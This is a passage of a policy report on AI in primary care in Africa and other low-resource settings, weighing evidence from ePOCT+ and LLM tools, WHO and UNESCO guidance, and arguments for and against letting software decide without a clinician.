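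*Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) describes a non-randomised trial in Rwanda in which antibiotic prescribing fell from 70.5% to 24.5%. Overall recovery was again similar. Severe outcomes, mostly hospital stays not planned at the first visit, affected 0.66% of children in the ePOCT+ centres and 0.36% in the comparison centres. The researchers suspect that the ePOCT+ centres had sicker patients, because they found no significant difference when the comparison centres later adopted the tool. But the rate in those centres also rose, to 0.58%, and the numbers were too small to rule out a real increase.

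None of these trials tested the software alone. The facilities also received training, regular mentoring, CRP tests and devices that measure oxygen in the blood. A similar algorithm without the CRP test had a smaller effect in Kenya and Senegal. In *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms*, Langet, Faye and colleagues (2025) found that antibiotic prescribing for children aged two months to five years fell by 22.6 percentage points from 74.9%. A long strike by health workers in Senegal had also reduced use of the algorithm.

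### Why better detection has not filled hospital beds

Electronic algorithms have done much less for the sickest children. A companion trial, also called *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms* (Beynon, Mhalu and colleagues, 2025), followed 157,677 children under five in India and Tanzania. Some facilities received oxygen meters, and in Tanzania some also received an algorithm. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the trial did not find that more sick children reached hospital promptly or that fewer suffered severe complications, meaning death or a late or unplanned hospital stay.

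Part of the reason is that a warning often doesn't get a child to hospital. In Kenya and Senegal, Langet and colleagues found that health workers referred only 11.4% of children in the girl's age group whose oxygen readings were low enough to call for urgent referral. In Rwanda, fewer than 15% of the children whom clinicians advised to go to hospital had been admitted within a week. Software that took over the referral decision could remove the worker's hesitation, but the girl would still need a vehicle, and her father would still have to agree to pay for it.

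### How far the tablet already decides

ePOCT+ is decision support, because the nurse or clinical officer can reject anything it proposes. Workers in Rwanda used that freedom. They turned down about a quarter of the proposed diagnoses, and about a quarter of all the antibiotics they prescribed were ones they had added themselves. They rarely refused an antibiotic that the tablet had proposed. They also held back on referral. The tool led them to record a severe diagnosis, the kind that calls for referral, at 12% to 13% of visits, but they recommended referral at only about 3% to 7%.

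Refusing the tablet's advice can bring scrutiny, though. In both countries, dashboards compared each facility's antibiotic prescribing with its neighbours', and mentors discussed the results with staff. Kulinkina and colleagues interpret the added antibiotics as "persistent reliance on clinical judgement" and recommend more mentoring to reduce it. They may well be right, since so many of those prescriptions were probably unnecessary. But if a programme treats disagreement with the tablet as a fault to correct, it expects workers to obey, even if the tablet lets them refuse.

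A worker also influences the result through what she enters. During testing, some clinicians ticked a sign that led to a severe diagnosis and then disagreed with the diagnosis, so the developers highlighted the answers that always lead to referral. The highlighting encourages workers to take care with those answers, but a worker who doesn't want to refer a patient can also use it to see which signs to leave unticked.

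A trained nurse can see from looking at the girl that the proposed plan makes no sense, but a new worker who has never treated pneumonia without the tablet may have no basis for refusing it. For that worker, the software comes close to making the decision unsupervised. Someone could always override the software in the trials, so they can't show how children would fare if nobody ever did.

### The same child and a large language model

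A health worker can type or say something like "girl of two, hot for two days, coughing, barely drinking" to an LLM, which generates a likely diagnosis and a plan. The worker doesn't have to start with danger signs or fill in 30 boxes. The LLM can also respond to a detail that no branch of a decision tree covers, such as a herbal remedy the grandmother gave.

That flexibility moves some decisions from the worker to the model. "Barely drinking" might mean that the girl is thirsty but fussy, or that she can't drink, which is a danger sign. A worker using the chart has to choose. An LLM may prompt the worker to clarify, or may apply one meaning without showing that it has done so. The note also lacks a breathing rate. A well-designed tool would request one, but an LLM can produce a confident plan without it. *Software could decide here which question to ask next and when it has enough information.*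 Penda Health's experience in Kenya suggests that missing information is common. PATH reports that when Penda compared an LLM's triage advice with clinicians' decisions and national guidelines, the disagreements came largely from incomplete notes.

Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026), two of whom work for the Gates Foundation, argue in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* for combining the two kinds of software, with an LLM handling the conversation and fixed guideline rules determining the action. The LLM would translate the mother's words into signs and ask for the missing breathing count, and the rules would place the girl in a pink, yellow or green box. Experts could inspect the rules in advance, but they would still have to test the LLM's translation, because if it records "barely drinking" as "drinking", the rules will not flag a danger sign.

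### LLM tools for health workers

If the girl lived in Nigeria, she might see a community health extension worker with a basic mobile phone. The worker can call CHEWA, a toll-free service from the company Viamo, without an internet connection, describe the case aloud and hear advice generated by an LLM. An earlier Nigerian study found that such workers did well when they could consult a doctor by phone. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) describes research into whether an LLM could play a similar role without depending on a doctor's availability. No doctor checks the advice before the worker hears it, and the worker decides what to do for the girl.

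SMARThealth GPT, the chatbot for India's Accredited Social Health Activists, also answers in real time. Clinicians graded sample answers in English during development, but they can't check each reply that a worker receives in a village. In simulated fieldwork, a Telugu-speaking worker asked about vomiting in pregnancy, *vanthulu*. The speech software transcribed this as *panthulu*, and the chatbot replied about vaginal discharge. The reply confused the worker, who therefore knew something had gone wrong. A wrong but plausible answer would be harder to notice. In the two-year-old's case, a similar transcription error could make the chatbot miss "vomits everything", which is a danger sign.

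A pilot in Rwanda also automates some of the information-gathering. Software records community health workers' consultations in Kinyarwanda, and researchers are testing whether an LLM can use the recordings to improve diagnosis and referral. Because the worker no longer chooses what to enter, the recording could include details she would have left out, but the advice might also be based on a record that nobody has read.

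At Penda's clinics, clinical officers see the LLM's comments on their own notes. In all four cases, a health worker reviews the decision about the patient, but no one checks the message before it reaches the worker. How much this review protects the patient depends on the worker. Teams working on such tools in six countries met to assess them with local cases, and PATH reports that most tools handled the core medicine well but were weaker at explaining what to do next. The teams working on maternal health and antibiotics found that LLMs sometimes missed local danger signs. Workers can make up for this if they already know the signs, but not if they rely on the tool to learn them.

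### When the mother writes from home

Now suppose the mother hasn't left home. It is nine in the evening, the dispensary is shut, and she sends a message asking whether her daughter can wait until morning. *Software could decide whether she sets out tonight.*

It would have to do so with less information than in any of the cases above. The mother can say whether the girl is drinking, vomiting or hard to wake, and perhaps count her breaths if someone explains how, but she has no malaria test or oxygen meter. Her answers may be enough to recognise many emergencies, but they are rarely enough to choose a treatment. If the service wrongly advises her to bring the girl in, the mistake is easy to correct, though the trip is wasted. If it advises her to wait, the girl's safety depends on the next contact. The service could correct some of its mistakes by writing again at midnight to ask whether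 the girl was still drinking.

Services for patients differ in who reads the messages:

- In Kenya, the non-profit Jacaranda Health runs PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. Software sorts incoming questions by urgency so that helpdesk staff can deal with the most serious first. The ranking takes effect before anyone has read the message, so if the software puts a dangerous symptom low in the queue, the delay is an unsupervised decision even though a person eventually replies.
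- In Kenya and Senegal, the company Dimagi has experimented with chatbots that use recorded voice messages and familiar local characters to encourage healthier behaviour. General health education carries less risk than advice about a particular sick child, but a mother may not respect that boundary when she types her question.
- A mother with a smartphone can also ask a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, or the assistant built into WhatsApp in many countries. No clinician reads the reply, and no local health programme decides when the chatbot should tell her to go to a clinic.

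Brey and colleagues see value in this kind of advice, because families often spend time and money on a visit only to learn that they could have managed at home. They want developers to define and test the point at which a tool sends someone to a clinic, and to test how well it works in local languages. They also say that frontline workers remain accountable for decisions, but this doesn't settle who is accountable when the mother acts on a chatbot's reply, because no frontline worker is involved.

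### Renewing a medicine

The girl's grandmother takes tablets for high blood pressure and has to return to the clinic each month for more. Renewing the prescription is a narrower decision than treating the girl, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The system would need a recent blood pressure reading and details of any missed doses, side effects or new medicines. For some drugs it would also need a blood test result. The grandmother could supply most of this information herself, and a pharmacist or community health worker could take her blood pressure.

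If a grandmother has taken a common blood pressure tablet safely for years, one wrong renewal will usually do little harm before her next check. Refusing to renew it may be worse, since that stops a treatment that works. Wrong renewals are riskier for a drug such as insulin, where a wrong dose can cause serious harm within hours. Health services already renew some medicines without a fresh clinical decision each time. For example, HIV programmes give patients who are doing well several months' supply at once. *Software could decide whether the grandmother gets her usual tablets or sees a clinician first.* There is much less evidence that AI can do this safely in low-resource settings than there is for children's antibiotics.

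### The decisions compared

The first five rows of this table cover the decisions based on an image or a test. The last column describes usual practice, which varies between programmes.

| Decision | Evidence | Can a mistake be put right? | Present oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a sputum test for TB after a chest X-ray | Many accuracy studies and a WHO recommendation; little on survival | A needless test is harmless; a missed case may spread until the person returns | Software may decide; a sputum test comes before treatment |
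| Who sees a specialist for diabetic eye disease | Accuracy studies; a randomised trial in Rwanda found more people attended | Usually, if the patient has regular checks | None before an autonomous result; a specialist examines those who attend |
| How far along a pregnancy is | Accuracy close to expert sonographers' in one study | Yes, until a decision such as a transfer in labour depends on it | A midwife uses the estimate but usually can't check it |
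| Whether a blood slide shows malaria | Mainly accuracy against microscopists or genetic tests | Needless drugs are fairly safe; a missed infection can kill within days | A technician, if the clinic has one |
| Whether to treat cervical precancer | Mainly accuracy against biopsy | Treatment is permanent but usually minor; the next screening may be years away | The nurse who examines and treats |
| Whether a sick child is an emergency | Large trial of oxygen meters and algorithms found no fewer severe complications | A needless alarm, yes; a missed emergency, often not | A health worker decides |
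| Whether to refer to hospital | Tools detect more severe illness, but few of the children flagged reach hospital | A wasted trip, yes; a missed referral, only if someone notices in time | A health worker advises and the family decides |
| Which diagnosis to act on | Algorithms make assessment more complete, though still far from full | Usually, if someone sees the child again | A health worker accepts or rejects the suggestion |
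| Whether to give a child an antibiotic | Randomised trial in Tanzania: far fewer prescriptions, similar recovery | A worker can start a withheld drug later; resistance is hard to reverse | A health worker can override, but dashboards and mentors discourage it |
| Whether to renew a medicine | Little on AI in low-resource settings | Depends on the drug; stopping treatment can also harm | A clinician, or a fixed supply between reviews |
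| What to tell a patient who writes from home | Early, and mostly about services that differ widely | Advice to come in, yes; advice to wait, only with follow-up | Ranges from helpdesk staff to nobody |

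## The case for keeping the final decision with a clinician

Most official bodies that have written about AI in medicine want a person to make the final decision about a patient. They accept that software can read X-rays, sort messages and suggest treatments. But they think a patient should always have someone who knows her case, can overrule the software and will answer for the result.

### What WHO and UNESCO recommend

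In 2021 guidance, reissued by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2022), WHO called for people to "remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". How closely they oversee an AI system may depend on its risks, but a clinician should be able to override it.

The same WHO guidance in effect presumes that a person should decide, but it accepts that AI may make specific, well-defined decisions if compelling clinical evidence shows that AI makes them better than a person does. It adds that leaving such decisions to people could then cause avoidable illness and death. WHO's recommendation on TB software, also from 2021, fits this exception.

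WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) covers large multi-modal models, which can handle images or sound as well as text. One danger it describes is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. According to CGTN Africa's *WHO issues AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*, WHO fears that both clinicians and patients will overlook errors or hand over decisions they should make themselves.

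*External facing* (Pujari, 2026), an entry on WHO's AI portal, is stricter. It permits AI that assists health professionals but lists "relying solely on AI for clinical decisions without human oversight" as not allowed. The entry also refers users to WHO's code of conduct, so it probably applies to WHO's staff and not to health ministries.

In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states, including African governments, adopted a legally non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. They agreed that, as a rule, life-and-death decisions "should not be ceded to AI systems", and that a human should have the final say when a decision would be hard to reverse. For health, they went further and asked governments to ensure that humans always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. Taken literally, this includes renewing a prescription for blood pressure tablets, which is seldom a matter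 of life and death. The health provision refers to "humans", not "doctors". UNESCO's members also count public oversight as a form of human oversight, and some writers would give the state most of the responsibility for oversight.

Doctors' organisations often speak of "augmented" intelligence to stress that software should add to a clinician's judgement, as the World Medical Association does in its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*. In South Africa, Mothudi argues in *AI brings universal health coverage closer* that judgement, empathy and accountability "cannot be outsourced" and that the physician remains ultimately responsible. Mothudi heads the Board of Healthcare Funders, an industry body, and doesn't speak for the government.

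### What the clinician is there to do

Supporters of human review usually argue that a clinician can correct the software's errors, consider what the patient wants, explain the decision and answer for it.

Some errors happen because the software lacks information. Suppose an app renews a woman's prescription for enalapril, a common blood pressure drug, for another three months because her readings are good and she hasn't missed a dose. A nurse would see that she is five months pregnant. Enalapril can seriously harm a fetus, so she needs a different drug. A better app would ask about pregnancy, but its designers can't anticipate every question that matters. Whitehead (2026), in *‘AI Is Not There to Replace a Physician’*, reports that Franck Tchafa, a health technology expert, similarly wants clinicians to stay involved because technology misses context, history and non-verbal cues.

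Software can also get the medicine right and still recommend something the patient doesn't want. For example, an 80-year-old woman with advanced heart failure who lives four hours from a hospital may prefer to stay at home with her family, even if she dies sooner. A system designed to maximise survival would recommend the hospital anyway. A clinician can ask her what she wants and change the plan. WHO worries that patients may feel unable to refuse a machine's recommendation because they can't argue with it, or because they assume it must be right. WHO suggests systems that rank several options instead of giving one, but this would help only if someone discussed the options with her.

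Suppose the man in Nairobi with a fever, a long cough and an X-ray score of 62 had TB five years ago. A clinician who knows how the software works can tell him that old scars often raise the score, that he may not have TB again, and that the sputum test will help show whether he does. Without that explanation, he may panic or skip the test.

Clinicians can't always explain an AI system's output. WHO describes a doctor whose software recommends a drug and a dose without showing how it chose them. WHO suggests that in such cases it may matter more to explain how the system was tested and whether it works for patients like this one. WHO assumed at the time that nobody could reason with an algorithm. An LLM will now give reasons when a patient asks, but those reasons may sound plausible without reflecting how it reached its answer.

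When a patient is harmed, it is easier to establish who is responsible if a clinician made the final decision. Suppose the mother who writes at nine in the evening is told to wait until morning, and her daughter dies in the night. If a nurse gave the advice, the family knows whom to ask, and her employer can investigate what she knew and why she gave it. If software gave the advice, the company that built it and the health ministry that used it may blame each other. WHO calls this the "many hands" problem, and warns that the family may get no compensation and that nobody may find the cause.

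But the clinician who makes the final decision isn't necessarily the right person to blame. WHO points out that she may not have chosen the software, doesn't control it and may not understand it. If she alone were accountable, developers could escape responsibility for their own mistakes. WHO would still hold her partly accountable, since a clinician who faced no consequences might approve whatever the software recommends. It would spread responsibility among everyone who develops and deploys the system, and have people supervise the algorithm at points both before and after it is put to use.

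Of the four purposes, respecting the patient's wishes depends most on talking with the patient. A programme can catch some errors without such a conversation, by testing the software beforehand or reviewing a sample of cases. A health authority could also accept responsibility for a system without looking at each case, though that wouldn't help a patient who needed someone to notice she was pregnant.

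### One faulty rule in every clinic

Supporters of human review argue that the pattern of mistakes matters as well as the number. Health workers may make more mistakes than good software does on a narrow task, but a nurse who misunderstands a guideline harms patients in one clinic, while a faulty rule in a national system harms similar patients in every clinic that uses it.

WHO gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when a medical institution in California used a formula to share out scarce vaccine doses among its staff. The formula, which was a set of fixed rules and not AI, gave very few doses to the workers most at risk and favoured senior doctors at low risk. If each department had drawn up its own list, some would probably have made the same mistake, but others would not.

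Repeated errors also make a second opinion less useful. Suppose each nurse misses 20% of severely ill children, independently of the others. If every child saw two nurses, the two together would miss only 4%. Now suppose software misses 10%, half the nurses' error rate. If it misses the same children every time, 10% will still be unrecognised after a second visit, even at another clinic that uses the same software.

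This example makes the nurses look too reliable, because people who train together and use the same charts share habits, so their errors overlap. In both Tanzania and Rwanda, for instance, health workers without ePOCT+ prescribed antibiotics to far more children than probably needed them. The example also makes the software look less reliable than it is, because a child who is getting worse may show new signs by the second visit. And developers can correct a faulty rule in every connected clinic within days, while retraining thousands of nurses takes years.

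Somebody has to notice an AI tool's error before anyone can correct it. In a South African comparison of TB software, one program wrongly flagged most people who had had the disease before. A nurse in a single clinic might see a few puzzling referrals and not look into them, but someone who collected the results from dozens of clinics would see the pattern. allAfrica's *Smarter Healthcare, Unequal Outcomes?* recommends testing a tool on data from the rural and urban clinics that will use it, because it may miss more cases in one population than in another.

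Regulators could look for systematic errors in the software, but WHO warned in 2021 that those in poorer countries may lack the expertise to find them. Wealthier regions are struggling too. About two-thirds of the 53 countries in WHO's European region use AI for diagnosis, but only 8% have an AI strategy for health, according to WAM's *WHO warns of AI governance gap in European hospitals* (2026). Where regulators can't yet monitor the software, the clinicians using it may be the only people who can notice its errors. That is a good reason to have them report and pool the cases in which they disagree with it, but it doesn't show that they must approve every case.

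### What if there is no clinician?

The main objection to requiring a clinician is that there often isn't one. If a doctor must approve every decision, a village without a doctor can't use the software, and its patients keep whatever care they have now. In its 2021 guidance, WHO accepts that a use of AI whose risks outweigh its benefits in a rich country may be worthwhile in a country with too few health workers. But it also says that even an emergency doesn't justify using unproven technology.

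Supporters of human review reply that a doctor could review cases remotely or review only the doubtful ones, or that a trained health worker who isn't a doctor could do the reviewing. All three options take staff time.

Nobody seems to have published good measurements of how long a review takes in these clinics, so the figures below are illustrative. Suppose 10,000 people each visit a clinic twice a year, for a total of 20,000 visits. Suppose also that a routine review takes three minutes and a doubtful case takes six.

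| Who reviews what | Reviews a year | Staff time a year | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote doctor reviews every case | 20,000 | 1,000 hours of doctors' time | Patients leave before the answer comes |
| A remote doctor reviews the 10% of cases the software finds doubtful | 2,000 | 200 hours of doctors' time | Nobody sees the errors the software makes confidently |
| A nurse or clinical officer reviews every case during the visit | 20,000 | 1,000 hours of their time, plus training | The reviewer may be unable to recognise the error |

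Africa has roughly 2.6 doctors for every 10,000 people, according to TechCabal's *Experts say AI’s promise in African healthcare hinges on ownership* (2026). Split among them, 1,000 hours of remote review a year comes to about 385 hours each, or roughly a fifth of an 1,800-hour working year. But most of these doctors already have full wards, often in distant cities. If only one in ten could take part, each would have more than 3,800 hours of reviewing a year, which is over two full-time jobs.

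A clinician must also be available whenever patients seek care. Keeping one doctor on duty day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time doctors, however few messages arrive. Districts in a large region could share that cost, but one district probably couldn't afford it alone. Letting cases wait until morning is cheaper for the health service but worse for patients. In the Rwandan eye-screening trial, fewer people went to the referral clinic when human grading delayed their results.

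A clinician could review only the doubtful cases. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic propose a version of this for AI systems that carry out several steps of a task. The clinician would have to approve high-impact decisions, and the system would also send her cases with missing data, inconsistencies or unreliable recommendations. Their article does not report a trial of the proposal, and Dinc works for the research institute of a medical technology company.

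In the example, selective review takes each of the 2.6 doctors about 77 hours a year, or two weeks' work. The saving depends on the software identifying doubtful cases. Suppose it makes 1,000 mistakes in the 20,000 visits and half of them are among the 2,000 cases it refers. The doctors then have a chance to correct 500 mistakes, but the other 500 reach patients without a doctor's review.

Doctors could also check a random 2% of the remaining 18,000 cases, which would take 18 hours a year. They would see about 10 of the 500 hidden mistakes. This would protect very few patients directly, but the programme could estimate from it how many mistakes it was missing. Dinc and Ardic also want programmes to track how often clinicians override the system and whether it performs worse for some groups of patients, which might reveal a faulty rule sooner.

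Selective review works best when programme managers decide in advance which cases a person must always review. They could require review for any newborn, any pregnant woman with a danger sign and any decision not to refer a child who can't drink. Each added group takes more staff time, but whether the most important cases get reviewed would no longer depend on the software's estimate of its reliability.

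Sub-Saharan Africa has about 14.5 nurses per 10,000 people. If they did the reviewing instead of doctors, the 1,000 hours a year needed for that population would come to only about 69 hours per nurse. But the nurse who reviews a case is usually also treating the patient. A clinical officer who sees 30 patients a day and spends three extra minutes on each loses 90 minutes, enough time for about eight consultations of the usual length at Penda's clinics. The loss will be smaller if the software saves time elsewhere in the visit.

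A two-week training course for 100 nurses would also take 1,000 working days from their clinics before they reviewed any cases, and new staff would need the course as others left. The course could teach a nurse to check whether the software had the right facts, recognise danger signs and ask what the patient wants, but not to interpret X-rays as a radiologist would. She could usefully review the enalapril renewal but would review the X-ray score poorly, and even well-qualified reviewers sometimes accept a machine's mistakes. For the X-ray, a sputum test protects the patient better than the nurse's approval does.

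## The case for letting AI decide where no clinician is available

Kenya has 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people, or about one for every 230,000, according to *The Risk of Standing Still* (2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments. Requiring a radiologist to check every X-ray read by software is meant to give each patient a second reading, but it could leave patients at rural clinics without any reading.

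Some researchers who think clinicians defer to software too readily still accept part of this argument. Those quoted in Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* call oversight that depends on a person always being available "structurally unrealistic" in many poorer countries.

### Moving oversight from the clinic to the state

Some legal scholars propose moving human oversight from the bedside, where nobody may be competent to judge the system's output, to the state. The state would test and certify a system before any clinic used it, and patients would have a legal remedy if the system harmed them. A health worker who can't read X-rays could then act on a certified program's result, much as she gives a vaccine she has no way to test.

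The proposal rests on the human right to science, everyone's right to share in the benefits of scientific progress. This right requires governments to remove rules that, without good reason, keep useful technology from people, and to make sure the technology is safe. Ho (2023), in *Implementing the human right to science in the regulatory governance*, had already used this right to support regulating medical devices throughout their life instead of assessing them only once.

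Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* that governments have a duty not to restrict medical AI unnecessarily, and may have to pay for it where it improves health at a reasonable cost. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for considering the harm a system might do but not its benefits.

These arguments assume that the state can tell a good system from a bad one. A state that can't govern a company in effect lets the company govern itself, according to the University of Cape Town's *Who Governs the Algorithm?* (2026), which discusses the collapse of the digital health company Babylon Health. Even a capable regulator in the capital can't notice that a particular woman is pregnant, so state certification suits a narrow task such as reading an X-ray better than renewing her tablets.

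### What delay costs

The Tony Blair Institute argues that regulators study the harm a new tool might do but seldom the harm of going without it. Doctors routinely compare the two, giving toxic chemotherapy because untreated cancer is worse. But an official who approves a harmful tool may have to answer for it, while hardly anyone asks who was responsible when patients fall ill waiting for a useful one. The Institute wants regulators to judge each tool against the care people actually get.

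The Institute adds that delay does the most harm in poor countries, which have few spare staff to make up for a missing tool. Delay also doesn't stop people from using AI, since patients already consult consumer chatbots and some clinicians use new tools without permission. The Institute cites community health workers as a precedent. Governments gave them a central role from the 1970s, accepting some risk to reach people whom doctors didn't, and there are now more than six million. The precedent is only partial, because community health workers can often tell when a case is beyond their ability, and can send the patient to someone else.

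The Institute also cites the millions of deaths a year that good care could prevent, but that figure doesn't measure how many deaths would result from delaying a particular tool. Delaying a tool for two years of trials would lead to 200 more deaths if the tool would have prevented 100 a year. If it would instead have caused 50 extra deaths a year, and the trials reveal this, the delay prevents 100 deaths. Nobody knows which case applies until someone has tested the tool, so the argument against delay is strongest for tools that already have good evidence.

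Vota (2025) makes a stronger moral case in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* He thinks withholding AI in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) will soon be as hard to defend as withholding any other life-saving treatment, because the alternative is often no care at all. He relies partly on a Microsoft system that diagnosed far more accurately than doctors, but Microsoft tested it on difficult published cases, which have little in common with the case of a child with a cough at a dispensary.

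Sometimes the unavailable clinician is needed for only one step. Muyskens, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *When can we Kick (Some) Humans “Out of the Loop”?*, discuss software that measures narrowing of the spinal canal on MRI scans. In some places the backlog is so long that nobody reads certain scans, so the choice is between a machine's reading and none. *Deus Sine Machina* has a similar example from endoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the body with a camera. She normally sends any growth she removes to a pathologist, and where pathologists are scarce the results take weeks. If software could reliably recognise harmless growths on the spot, she could throw them away, and a hospital without enough pathologists could offer cancer screening.

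### Writing the comparison as an inequality

Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to let an AI system make a certain decision alone. Some of its patients already get care of some kind, and the system would reach others for the first time. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of people in these two groups. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average harm a person in each group can expect with the system, and b₁ and b₂ the average harm without it. On the comparative-risk view, the ministry should delegate the decision if

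n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ < n₁b₁ + n₂b₂

The system's mistakes will harm some newly reached people, but some would also come to harm if nobody reached them. A regulator who looks only at the mistakes leaves out this second harm (b₂).

The numbers in this example are invented. In one district, 1,000 children fall ill, and 100 of them need a hospital. A phone service could ask parents about symptoms and let software decide which children should go. Each child who needs the hospital and isn't sent counts as 20 points of harm, and each needless journey counts as one point.

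| Who decides | Children missed | Needless journeys | Harm in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 20 | 90 | 490 |
| Nobody, and every child stays at home | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
| A minimally trained worker | 40 | 30 | 830 |
| An overstretched clinician who sees every child | 10 | 54 | 254 |
| The same clinician, who sees only 500 while the rest stay at home | 55 | 27 | 1,127 |
| The clinician for 500 and software for the other 500 | 15 | 72 | 372 |

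The software makes the same mistakes in every comparison, so whether it should decide depends on what care is otherwise available. It does about a quarter as much harm as having no care, and less harm than the minimally trained worker. If the clinician can see every child, the ministry should leave the decision to her, because she does about half as much harm as the software.

If she has time for only half the children, the result reverses. The average expected harm is 0.254 points for the 500 she sees and 2 points for the 500 who stay at home, or about 1.13 points across all the children. With software the average is 0.49, so by the inequality, software should replace her. But the ministry would do less harm than under either arrangement if it kept her for the children she sees and used software for the others. The inequality compares only two arrangements at a time, so a ministry has to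 test every arrangement it could afford, including decision support.

Replacing the clinician would also raise the combined harm to the children who now see her from 127 points to 245, even though the district's total would fall by more than half. Prince and colleagues accept slight reductions in quality if many more people gain access to care, but nearly doubling the harm to one group is more than a slight reduction. They also want governments to check who would be worse off, because a better total can hide losses among people who were already badly off.

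The result also depends on how many points each outcome is given. The software misses 20 fewer children than the minimally trained worker but sends 60 more on needless journeys, so it is better only if missing a child is worse than three needless journeys, as most parents would agree it is. The 20 points also apply only if a child sent to hospital gets there and is treated. If only one family in five followed the software's advice to go, its advantage over no care would shrink from 1,510 points to 302. The ePOCT+ trial in Rwanda suggests that a share this low is realistic.

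With real patients, b₂ is often the hardest number to find, because nobody keeps records on people who never reach care. Trials are needed to show how AI alone compares with existing care, and few have tested this directly.

### What supporters would still leave to people

Most supporters of this argument want less than full autonomy. The Tony Blair Institute asks for regulators, independent of government, to check tools for bias, monitor them after approval, and reassess them periodically because some AI systems change with use. It considers diagnosis without a clinician a high-risk use that needs far closer scrutiny than appointment software. But it also warns governments against starting with safe, minor tools and never going further, since many of the tools that could help most also carry the most risk. It acknowledges that its ranking of tools by risk and benefit is a qualitative judgement.

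Muyskens and colleagues would remove the radiologist from the reading of spinal scans, but the patient would still see a doctor before and after the scan. So far the software has worked only alongside radiologists, whose reporting time it cut from about ten minutes to three. They set three conditions for letting it work alone:

- It makes no more mistakes than human experts do.
- A mistake is unlikely to do serious harm.
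- Patients gain a great deal from faster, cheaper or more accurate results.

The requirement to match experts is stricter than the inequality. The software in the invented example misses twice as many children as the clinician, so it would fail this requirement even in a village that has no clinician. It would also fail the condition about serious harm, because a child it wrongly keeps at home could die. Spinal narrowing is rarely fatal, and a surgeon who examines the patient can catch a misread scan. A district without a surgeon lacks that safeguard and, as Muyskens and colleagues concede, it also lacks the treatment.

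Vota would also keep human caregivers. He would have software look for tuberculosis on X-rays while community health workers explain the result and support the patient through treatment. Chris Zielinski, commenting on the article, replied that a trained person should always manage the AI, because software can't take responsibility for an error. He also asked what staffing benefit would remain if a physician had to be present every time. The proposal based on the right to science is the most direct answer to his question, since it would let certified software work with no expert present.

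### The level of care can change

Budgets partly determine the existing care that the comparison treats as fixed. Health Policy Watch's *Time to rethink global health recruitment as Africa’s health workers deserve better* blames part of Africa's shortage on rich countries that train too few health workers and recruit from abroad. Money is also short within Africa. Many trained health workers there have no job, so some governments could improve care by hiring them, without training anyone new. Ghana's health minister, Kwabena Minta Akandoh, told a workforce forum that plans must become budget commitments and jobs, according to the Ghana News Agency's *African leaders call for urgent action to tackle health Workforce crisis* (2026).

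Cheap software could make those commitments easier to avoid. A finance minister who hears that a phone service covers a district has one more reason not to pay for nurses there. In the newsletter International Health Policies, critics of a plan by OpenAI and the Gates Foundation argue that AI can help health workers see more patients but can't replace them. *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health* adds that the people who build and manage the software would gain control over decisions local staff used to make.

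In the invented district, the minimally trained worker scored 830 points and the software 490. If, after a year's training, she missed only 15 children and sent 45 on needless journeys, she would score 345, which is better than the software. A ministry that compares the software with her present performance would delegate the decision, and might then cancel the training that would have made delegation unnecessary.

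Prince and colleagues reply that governments don't have to choose between AI and ordinary care, and that AI can help deliver ordinary care where building clinics costs too much. They don't want money for AI to be taken from basic services. Their reply answers the objection in principle, but a small health budget may not cover both.

A better reply is that training takes a long time and children are ill now. Sub-Saharan Africa produced about 255,000 health graduates in 2022, according to McKinsey's *Overcoming sub-Saharan Africa’s health workforce paradox*. Health Policy Watch puts Africa's shortfall in 2030 at 6.1 million workers, or about 24 years of graduates at that rate. Even if governments hired every unemployed health worker tomorrow, many villages would have no health worker for years.

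A government could use software in the meantime and set a date for reviewing the decision. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of arguments about whether medical AI must be explainable, describes the view that places with few experts may adapt the standard to local conditions, but only until people there have equal access to experts. A ministry could attach a similar condition to any decision it delegates, and at each review compare the software with the staff it could have trained by then. There seems to be little evidence on whether ministries hire fewer people after adopting AI.

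### When "better than nothing" excuses a poor tool

Almost any tool looks good compared with no care, and companies that sell one have an obvious reason to choose that comparison. Some supporters of AI also worry about this comparison. ICTworks' *5 questions to ask of every digital health AI solution design* argues that waiting for perfect tools leads to deaths, but objects that "people are dying" has become "a license to scale tools that have not earned it". Kempt, Freyer and Nagel, in *Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare*, also examine the temptation to lower standards where care is scarce.

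A tool can also be worse than nothing. Prince and colleagues point out that poor care can harm people through wrong diagnoses and treatment. In the "no care" row for the invented district, every sick child stays at home, but real parents use their own judgement. Suppose that, with no service, parents would still take 30 of the 100 children who need a hospital to one. If a weak program recognises only 25 of the 100 and its reassurance keeps the rest at home, 75 children would go without the care they need, compared with 70 if there were no program.

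Supporters can reply that this program would fail the inequality if it were applied honestly. That is true, but applying it requires measuring what patients do now, including how often they go to a hospital unprompted or see an informal provider. A company that claims its tool is better than nothing should have to provide that evidence for the district where it wants to sell. An independent regulator of the kind the Tony Blair Institute wants could demand it, if the regulator had the staff.

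Approval must also be limited to the place it was given for. A program that is right for a village with no health worker would do more harm than good in a clinic whose clinical officer makes fewer mistakes than the program does. The clinic may still be the easier place to install it, because it has electricity, an internet connection and a manager who wants to save money.

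## The case for putting health systems and local control first

Some critics think patients' outcomes depend less on who approves each AI output than on whether the clinic has medicines, who owns the software and who can switch it off. They therefore think that whether a clinician should supervise the AI is the wrong question to argue about.

### Why human review may protect nobody

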